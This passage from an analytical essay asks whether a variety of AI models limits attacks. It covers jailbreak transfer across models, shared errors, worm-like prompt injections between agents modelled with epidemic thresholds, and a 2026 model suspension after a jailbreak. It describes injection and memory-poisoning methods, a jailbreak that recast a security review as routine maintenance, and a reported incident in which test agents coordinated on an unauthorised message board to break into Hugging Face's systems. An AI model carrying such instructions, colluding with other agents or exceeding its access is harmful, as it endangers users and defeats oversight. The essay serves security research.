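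The drops in the number of attacks needed fit the idea that models that learn from the same teacher come to share weaknesses, but they could also mean that each model became easier to break. The measure counts a model that answers the plain request as already compromised, so the number falls when a model loses its ability to refuse. If the search never breaks the whole pool on a request, that request counts as needing one attack per model. If 22 of the 100 requests went from this outcome to needing two attacks, that alone would account for nearly all of the larger pool's drop from 5.408 to 4.072.

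A test on ten smaller models suggests that weaker individual models were not the only reason the pool became less robust. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, the pool's systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, while the average model's own robustness fell by 5.3%. These percentages measure different things, so the gap does not show how much of the pool's decline came from shared weaknesses. To find out, researchers could give a second pool the same amount of training, with a different teacher for each model. If that pool's systemic robustness fell just as far, the common teacher would not be the cause.

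The results are also a poor guide to the largest commercial models. The attack search had full access to the models' weights, which outsiders do not have for Claude, GPT or Gemini. The original models in the smaller pool had no safety training, so that pool cannot show how distillation affects a finished product's safeguards. Commercial developers also add filters outside the model, which can stop attacks that the model alone would not. A small model trained on a leading model's answers does not get those filters, so it may have the leading model's weaknesses without all of its protection.

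### Attacks that transfer in one direction

Red-teaming competitions provide evidence about larger models, including closed ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through hidden instructions. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants could not just pick the most famous one. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

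The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most easily hijacked models, worked on Opus, although they worked 25 to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus only 1 to 5% of the time. Only attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, worked on Opus more than 10% of the time.

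An earlier Gray Swan competition with 22 models had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks on the more robust models tended to work on the others, and that models from one developer had similar weaknesses. The two contests are not fully independent evidence, because they used the same platform and probably attracted some of the same people. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have made transfer look more common. The set of attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran included only 44 on Opus, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

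An attack that beats the hardest model to break is likely to be strong, so this pattern could appear even among models with no shared ancestry. In either case, if the leader is the hardest model to break, attacks developed against it will work on its rivals, while attacks developed against the rivals will mostly fail against the leader. If 60% of the damage passed from the leader to its rival and none passed back, the leader's final share in the first section's two-type model would rise from 62.5% to 89%. If the damage passed only from the rival to the leader, the leader's share would fall to 46%.

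Rare models therefore need to be at least as well defended as the leader, or different enough that the methods used to attack the leader fail on them. The old attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better defences could explain the difference, but some of it may come from Gemini 3 Pro being new, because the set included attacks made for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none made for its successor.

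### Mistakes that models share

Models also share ordinary mistakes, which researchers can measure in far more models than they can attack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

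Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Accurate models agree often just because they are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

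Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity score is about 0.5. The researchers' version of the score also accounts for how confident the models are in each option. They grouped models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers, to limit the influence of distillation. The most accurate groups had the most similar mistakes.

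These studies suggest that competition between developers will not by itself produce models with different weaknesses. But the evidence is indirect, because the studies measure wrong answers to quiz questions rather than jailbreaks. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same one independently. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the test will count it as a shared mistake. That would happen most often with accurate models, which make few real mistakes.

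Programming gives a cleaner test, because researchers can check each program's output against a reference program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding tools in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial test, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

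Most of the shared failures came from two similar conditions in the specification. Many programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three. A smaller circle is enough for some triangles, so these programs gave the wrong answer. The error appeared in all three languages and with several companies' models. Shared training is only one possible cause, because all the programs came from the same written task, and Knight and Leveson's human programmers had also tended to fail in the same places.

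Using several models can still help. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 218 of the 387. The vote could not correct an error that two of the three programs shared, and the worst trio still failed on 419 inputs.

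In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Using several models protects a company only to the extent that they fail on different inputs, so a second model used to look for attacks on the first may miss the ones that worked on the first.

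### Software that many models depend on

Models with different weaknesses can still depend on the same software. In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in one format. An application typically gives such a library its account keys for every model it uses and sends its users' requests through it. Malicious code in the library could steal from customers of many AI companies at once without breaking any of the models. Customers of a less popular model would be as exposed as those of the dominant one, and better safeguards in the model would not help them.

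An attack on a shared library gives customers little reason to change models. A business could replace the library and keep the same model, so any kill-the-winner effect would be on the variety of libraries. However, a developer who uses a common library can often switch models by changing a few settings, whereas Windows users had much more to give up if they left. Shared software could make customers quicker to abandon a model if it alone is attacked, even though it exposes all those customers to an attack on the library.

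## Attacks that spread from one AI agent to another

Some attacks spread from victim to victim like a worm, rather than harming many users from one place as a compromised software library does. They target agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a file editor. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to a company's other agents because they trust its messages. A document containing such instructions, found in a routine search, can also alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. If the agent copies the instructions into its own messages or files, it exposes any agents that read them next.

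Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that an attack spreads between agents only if there is a path between them and the recipient acts on what it receives. Some models are more likely to do so than others, so an attack that spreads easily among agents running the leading model might stop when it reaches agents running a different one.

### The epidemic threshold

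Let $R$ be the number of other agents that one infected agent would infect if all of them were susceptible. If only a fraction $s$ are susceptible and agents meet at random, it infects $Rs$ on average. The outbreak grows if $Rs$ is above one and dies out if

$$s < \frac{1}{R}.$$

With $R = 3$, the threshold is one third. If 30% of agents are susceptible, each infected agent infects 0.9 others, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches ten on average before it ends. If 40% are susceptible, each infects 1.2 others, and the outbreak keeps growing until susceptible agents become scarce. *Emergence* (2025) gives the same rule for vaccination, that an epidemic cannot take hold once a fraction $1 - 1/R$ of the population is immune. Mixed planting protected Yunnan's susceptible rice in the same way.

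*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) expresses $R$ as the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that a reader follows its instructions and passes them on. Thirty readers with a 10% chance each give $R = 3$. Cutting that chance to a tenth doesn't lower $R$ if each message also gets ten times as many readers. On a forum where every agent reads every post, $R$ passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents, even for the most resistant model in the paper's comparison.

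On a forum where every agent reads everything, running on a small share of the agents gives a model no protection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents run a susceptible model and the other 980 are immune. If an infected agent has a 10% chance of infecting each susceptible reader, it still infects about two of the other 19, which is an example of density dependence. Rarity protects a model only when each agent has a limited number of contacts, because contacts with immune agents then replace contacts with susceptible ones.

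Contacts are also rarely random. A company may run all its agents on one model, and those agents mostly exchange files with each other. If a model runs 20% of all agents but its agents have 80% of their contacts with each other, each infected agent infects 2.4 others running that model at $R = 3$, compared with 0.6 if contacts were random. Variety in the wider market does little to protect that company. For small teams, the threshold is only a rough guide. *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks* (2026) notes that the usual derivations assume large groups, and that outbreaks can stay small even far from the theoretical threshold.

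### When the other models are susceptible too

These examples treat every other model as immune. Suppose instead that the model an attack was made for has a share $m$ of agents, and that an exposed agent running any other model is $q$ times as likely to become infected. If all infected agents are equally contagious, the effective susceptible fraction is

$$s = m + (1-m)q.$$

With $R = 3$, each infected agent then infects this many others:

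| Target model's share | Others immune ($q = 0$) | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.80 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.95 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 1.92 | 2.40 |

When the target model has a 30% share, the protection disappears once the other models are about 5% as susceptible as the target. The transfer rates in the previous section were often much higher, though a hijacked agent will not necessarily infect others.

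Wu and colleagues allow every pair of models to have its own rate. An infected agent running model $a$ infects

$$K_{ba} = \frac{\lambda_{ab}\,q_{ab}}{\gamma_a}$$

agents running model $b$. Here $\lambda_{ab}$ is how often it sends them material, $q_{ab}$ is the chance that they act on it, and $\gamma_a$ is the rate at which infected agents recover or their operators isolate them. Two models can sustain an outbreak together that neither could sustain alone. If each infected agent infects 0.9 agents running its own model and 0.5 running the other, the total is 1.4, so the outbreak grows.

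Variety can still limit an outbreak that has passed the threshold. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) shows that, for a given average susceptibility, a uniform population has the largest final outbreak. With $R = 2$, an infection that leaves its hosts immune eventually reaches about 80% of a uniform population. If half the agents are nine times as susceptible as the rest, with the same average, it reaches only 51% of the population, infecting 84% of the more susceptible half and 19% of the less susceptible half.

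An AI agent that has recovered may not be immune, since it can read the same instructions again. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026) models infections that can recur in this way. It finds that diversity can speed up the early spread, but can lower the eventual level of infection when the infection is highly contagious.

### Agent Smith

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Agent Smith*, how fast such an attack could spread. They simulated up to a million agents, all running LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text. The agents chatted in random pairs, and each kept an album of recent images to use in later chats. The researchers put an altered image in some of the albums. An agent that used this image produced harmful output and passed the image to its partner. To save computing time, the researchers started the million-agent run with 1,024 agents already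 carrying the image. Almost all the agents had produced harmful output before the 32nd round.

In their equation, $c$ is the fraction of agents that carry the image, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the questions in a chat, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

The half appears because only half the agents ask questions in each round. The image dies out if $\beta$ is no more than $2\gamma$. Otherwise, the share of agents carrying it settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. If a carrier passes it on 80% of the time and loses it 10% of the time, $R$ is 4 and three quarters of the agents end up carrying it. Above the threshold, a large population offers little protection. With certain transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

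Gu and colleagues also ran a mixed population, in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used another model, InstructBLIP. The image reached almost all the agents of both kinds, because the researchers had designed it to work on both models. The run shows that variety offers little protection against an attacker who has prepared for every model in the population, but not how far an attack made for only one of them would have spread.

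### Assistants that share files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) studied newer models under more ordinary conditions. Each simulated world contained a group of people with personal assistants. The assistants had private memories and could not contact each other, but they read and wrote documents when their users asked, and the users exchanged those documents. The researchers planted malicious instructions in a document and recorded which assistants stored the attacker's goal in memory.

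In 36 worlds with 3 to 12 assistants, one poisoned document eventually affected 38% of assistants when they ran GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers then ran each model in three worlds with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents. The table shows the results from these larger worlds, along with the chance that an assistant took up the goal after reading an infected document, which was measured in the smaller worlds. The third column is $1/R$, calculated from the second.

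| Model | Infections caused by each early case | Threshold for susceptible share | Assistants reached | Chance of infection per infected document read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 76% | 60–80% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 47% | 77–97% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 64% | 90–100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 63% | 90–100% | 100% |

If these thresholds are right, a moderate number of immune assistants could have stopped every outbreak. But the thresholds are probably too high, because some assistants were already infected when the researchers counted the early cases, which lowers the estimate of $R$. The estimates are also based on only 19 to 30 early cases per model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the estimate for Kimi.

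None of the four models was close to immune. If a world contained all four in equal numbers, and a single attack worked on each as well as the one developed for it, the average chance of infection would be 85%, so mixing models would reduce the spread only slightly. But we don't know whether a single attack could work that well on all four, because every assistant in a world ran the same model and the researchers developed the attack separately for each model. They needed 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna. They gave up on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, though they expected a longer search to succeed. Variety might therefore make an attack more expensive to develop, even if it does little to slow the spread afterwards.

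The assistants' positions also mattered. More than half of the infected assistants in the larger worlds infected no others, while the top 20% caused 69% of the infections. Each of the three assistants that infected the most others was the most widely read in its run. *Emergence* explains that such hubs lower the threshold for an epidemic. If the few assistants whose documents everyone reads run a susceptible model, the attack can spread widely even when that model's overall share is small.

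The main attack also relied on an outside service that the attacker had to keep running. Without it, an attack on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fully infected only 21% of assistants. Blocking connections to unapproved services would therefore weaken the attack no matter which models people used.

### Does mixing models slow the spread?

No published experiment appears to have varied the proportions of different models in a population of agents and measured how fast an attack spread. The half-and-half run in *Agent Smith* comes closest. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studies debates in which one malicious member tries to influence the rest of a mixed group, which is different from an attack spreading across a population. It cautions against treating mixed groups as always unsafe or always beneficial.

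Tests of separate models give some evidence of whether mixing models would limit an attack's spread, but the results conflict. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports 2,250 trials on five models. The attack succeeded in 40% of trials even on the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5. With the five contacts per agent that the study uses in its projection, that rate gives an $R$ of 2, meaning that each infected agent infects two others on average. If the attack succeeded at the same rates when passing between different models, any mixture of the five would therefore be above the threshold for spread, an $R$ of 1. The study's projection of near-total infection within about five rounds assumes that every agent runs the most compliant model.

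In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between models. They developed instructions that persuade agents to take some action and recruit other agents, mostly by testing them on Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. An attack could therefore spread among Haiku agents but fail whenever it reached a Sonnet agent. The researchers predict, but have not shown, that ideas would be harder to keep intact in a more varied pool of agents.

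The researchers also found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune, even to new attacks developed to defeat the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the malicious instructions. Resistant agents can therefore reverse infections as well as block their spread, and the simple threshold does not account for these reversals. But the warning did not require a second model, so a company could protect a population of identical agents by changing their instructions.

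Outside the laboratory, the danger so far seems smaller than the simulations suggest. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked at activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start an outbreak but no evidence that any was very successful. In their own simulated social network, agents were more suspicious of what they read, and unrelated posts diluted the message.

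### The Hugging Face agents

Behaviour can also spread among agents without an outside attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated, and METR reported on the break-in in August. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks.

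This suggests that similar agents can draw each other into harmful behaviour, but we cannot tell from the numbers how many of the 700 joined because of the messages. Wu and colleagues note that the agents might have found the board independently or through information their tasks shared. Copies of the same model could also have reached the same bad idea without persuasion.

Wu and colleagues tested the persuasion step separately by giving agents work that another model had already begun in an unsafe way. Four AI services each faced 20 scenarios. They carried out a prohibited action 0 to 5% of the time on normal tasks and 40 to 95% of the time when given the unsafe work. The latter rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they received the harmful request directly. A modified Qwen model had written the unsafe beginnings, so this influence can cross from one model to another. The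 experiment did not test whether the recipients would pass the behaviour on.

### Slower spread and market share

In principle, spreading attacks could limit a dominant model's share more precisely than any other attack on AI. If infections drove users of a susceptible leader to immune rivals, the leader's share would fall to $1/R$, where outbreaks would stop and users would no longer have a reason to leave. With $R = 3$, a leader with 60% of agents would settle near one third. Marine viruses limit their hosts in the same way.

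These attacks would produce kill-the-winner dynamics only if users left the affected model, and nobody has shown that they do. An infected assistant can keep doing its ordinary work, so its user may never notice. In one log from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant wrote the summary its user had asked for and added the attacker's instructions underneath. Switching models would not remove those instructions from documents already in circulation, and a new assistant could pick them up if it was also susceptible. Users who did notice could add a warning to their assistant's instructions instead of switching models.

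Slower spread can even help the leader keep its users. An attack that infects only the leading model and leaves recovered agents immune, again with $R = 3$, eventually reaches 94% of agents if they all run that model. If 40% run immune rivals, it reaches about 73% of the leader's agents. The rivals' agents were never at risk, so only the leader's remaining users benefit from the slower spread, and they then have less reason to switch.

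## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that bypassed some of its safeguards. Anthropic cut off all the model's users to comply. People may never notice that their assistant is infected, but these users had to use something else for about 18 days, so the episode gives some evidence of whether users who lose a leading model go to its rivals.

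### Release, order and return

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems by finding software flaws. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

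Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration that Fable's safeguards had a weakness. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the episode to a phone call from Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so this was not simply an attack by a rival. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* summarises a reconstruction by Politico, in which one source says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

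In three calls on Friday 12 June, senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He argued that they had misunderstood the problem. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, a source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to take the model down.

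The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

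Fable 5 had been on sale for a little over three days before the order. Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The government's grounds

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says his letter raised the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, says the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and referred only to laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military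 could use for intelligence. Both agencies saw a copy of the letter, and their accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a general risk without giving evidence that anyone had misused the models.

Anthropic and officials who spoke anonymously are the sources for the link between the order and Amazon's findings. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that one senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, and had released Fable before the government could set up a clearinghouse to review such models under a recent executive order. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had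 tested Fable before its release and approved it.

Semafor reported a more serious suspicion, that a group linked to China might already have used the jailbreak. Financial Express noted that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic disputed it and said officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic earlier in 2026 also makes the order harder to interpret. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The government might have called a different developer and set a deadline for fixing the same flaw. Export-control experts told Reuters that the order's legal basis was doubtful, because customers use AI models remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access.

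### Anthropic's account

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, had mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and previously known.

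The company then gave the same tasks to other models. It says that many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. The eight were five other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

If so, Fable's safeguards had blocked something that was already easy to get elsewhere. Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a filter with this safety margin misses fewer harmful ones. A jailbreak can then get past the filter without reaching anything dangerous. The company says the bypass reached only this margin and revealed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also says no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

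Some outside evidence supports this account. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes her description of it. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control.

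More than 100 security experts and technology executives also signed an open letter arguing that other models could do the same work. The signatories wanted the models back for defensive use, so they had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic ran the test of eight models itself.

The government's concern is easier to understand as a worry about what might come next. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, and only its safeguards keep the public from using them. So a small gap in those safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model, even if the first output it allows is harmless. The size of that difference depends on how often a narrow bypass helps someone find a broad one, and the published accounts give no figure for that.

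### How close this comes to kill the winner

Of all the cases involving AI models, this one most closely resembles kill-the-winner dynamics. Anthropic had more paying customers among US businesses than any other developer. Someone found a weakness in its most capable public model, and that model went off sale while competing models stayed on sale.

But the pressure from a virus rises and falls with the number of its hosts, while the government's order had no such feedback. It would have removed Fable just as completely whether the model had a thousand users or a billion, and it ended when officials were satisfied with the repairs, not when Anthropic's share had fallen.

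Fable was also not yet widely used. Few companies can have depended on it three days after its release, and officials worried about its capabilities rather than its number of users. It was a "winner" only in the sense that it might have become dominant if nobody had interfered.

By Anthropic's account, eight other models could produce the same exploit demonstration, but the government withdrew none of them. A phage that can infect nine bacterial hosts, by contrast, usually harms all nine. In the first section's two-type model, $t$ is the fraction of an attack's damage that carries over to a rival. Here $t$ was zero because officials acted against only one developer, which has no parallel among bacteria. Fable's strictness may even have counted against it, since a model that answers borderline requests freely gives researchers no safeguard to bypass and so no jailbreak to report.

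If the government had applied the same standard to every model that could reproduce the demonstration, it would have had to withdraw much of Anthropic's range and two of OpenAI's models. Users would then have moved to models that officials had not tested or could not reach. That might have increased or reduced variety, but it would not have protected OpenAI from Anthropic.

*Quantitative Analysis*, a study of the suspension's effects on the market, reports that the government soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 as well, and that OpenAI complied although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected in public. This looks more like pressure on the newest American models than on the most popular one. Such pressure favours older models and those that anyone can download, since no order can recall copies that people already have.

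### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Its users can often change models by editing a setting, so any reaction to the suspension should appear there quickly. *Quantitative Analysis* used the service's daily data on 446 models to calculate each vendor's share of prompt tokens, the ones that users send to a model. In this table, the last two rows and the last column follow from the other figures:

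| Vendor | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change from 9–15 to 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −2.4 points |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 points |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 points |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 points |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −2.6 points |
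| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 points |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 points |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.6 points |
| Total | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 95.2% | −4.7 points |
| Effective number of vendors | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.2 | +1.4 |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the week of Fable's release and the last week of June. GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, grew from nothing to a 6.7% share. The effective number of vendors rose from 5.8 to 7.2. At first sight, these changes match what kill the winner predicts, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost.

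The figure of 7.2 depends on what explains the missing 4.8% in the last week. If vendors outside the table hold that share, the effective number is between 7.1 and 7.2, depending on how many there are. If an error lowered every listed vendor's share proportionally, the shares need rescaling to total 100%, and the effective number is 6.5. Variety increased in either case.

Anthropic's decline accounts for less than half of the increase, however. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share in the last week, with the difference coming only from vendors missing from the table, the effective number would still have risen to about 6.7. DeepSeek, which led on OpenRouter throughout the month, and MiniMax also lost share, and each contributed almost as much to the change as Anthropic did.

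MiniMax, Tencent, Google and DeepSeek had no model under suspension. MiniMax lost 28% of the share it held in the week of 9 June, Tencent 20%, Google 16%, Anthropic 15% and DeepSeek 10%. If the suspension had been the main cause of Anthropic's loss, we would expect Anthropic to have lost a noticeably larger proportion of its share than the other four, but it lost a smaller proportion than three of them.

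The choice of starting week also makes the loss look larger. Anthropic's share had risen by 1.6 points in the week it released Fable, so about half of the later fall only reversed that rise. Compared with the first week of June, its share was down 1.5 points. OpenRouter's total traffic was growing, and Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was 5.63 trillion tokens, 5% below its peak but about 23% above the week before the release.

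Daily figures for GLM are the best indication of cause. GLM-5.1, the older model, handled about 63 billion tokens a day before the suspension. On the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after Anthropic cut off Fable's users, it handled 42, 36 and 50 billion. If those users had been turning to GLM, its traffic should have risen on those days. It rose on Tuesday 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, reaching 262 billion tokens for the two models combined. By the end of the month, it had settled at about 330 billion a day.

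These figures also show that GLM's daily traffic in the week of 9 June was already about 1.3% of OpenRouter's total, so the weekly table overstates its growth by about one percentage point.

GLM-5.2 would probably have gained users even without the suspension, because it was new, good at coding, open-weight and about a tenth the price of Fable. The suspension may have helped by making developers more willing to try it, or by keeping its strongest competitor off the market during its first two weeks. To measure that effect, we would need to know what the people who used Fable between 9 and 12 June did next. We cannot tell this from vendor totals, because one developer may have left Claude for OpenAI while another left MiniMax for GLM.

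The count also stops on 29 June, two days before Fable came back. Traffic from July on would be a better test than anything in this table, because kill the winner requires the attacked type to lose share even after its defenders respond.

### What US businesses did

Ramp's data continue until October. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* covers June, the month of the suspension, when the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points. It kept rising or held steady afterwards:

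| Month | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 points |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 points |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 points |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 points |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 points |

Nothing in this table suggests that the suspension drove customers to OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor. OpenAI's share barely moved until September, when it gained 1.1 points, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. Fable had returned more than two months earlier, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra in September.

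The suspension could still have slowed Anthropic's growth. Anthropic gained 3.8 points in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and has not matched that gain since June. But more than half of US businesses now pay for AI, and growth has slowed across the market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes the slowdown in August, when OpenAI gained even less than Anthropic.

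A more serious problem is that Ramp counts paying customers, not how much they use, so it would miss most of the likely reactions. Someone who lost Fable on 12 June and used Claude Opus 4.8 for the rest of the month would still count as a paying customer, as would someone who moved nine tenths of their work to GPT-5.5 and kept a small Claude subscription.

Many businesses can do the latter. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid at least one AI vendor, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. Because of this overlap, the figures are not shares of a single total, and we can't use them to calculate an effective number of vendors. Ramp itself now questions how informative the measure is, since about 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. A few heavy users could move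 a large part of the market with little effect on the percentages in the table.

Ramp's data also help explain why OpenRouter looks different. In June, only 5.8% of the businesses that paid for AI used platforms that offer many vendors' models. These businesses typically spent about 23 times as much per employee as the median business paying for AI, and 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic. The developers most likely to try GLM were therefore few, unusually active and mostly still Anthropic customers.

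Money spent would be a better measure than the number of customers, but the available figures cover later months. Kharazian reports that spending on tokens grew in October by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months, and considers this weak by the company's standards. The post attributes this to unpopular Opus models, Fable's rules on customer data and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, and does not list the suspension as a cause.

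### Why Fable was easy to do without

Forrester, a research firm, judged that the direct loss from the suspension was limited because Fable had been on sale for only 72 hours and companies had not yet built much around it. They could go back to whatever they had used the week before. In many cases that was another Claude model, so Anthropic could keep the customer. If the government had suspended a model that companies had used for a year, more of their work would have stopped and more of them might have looked for another supplier.

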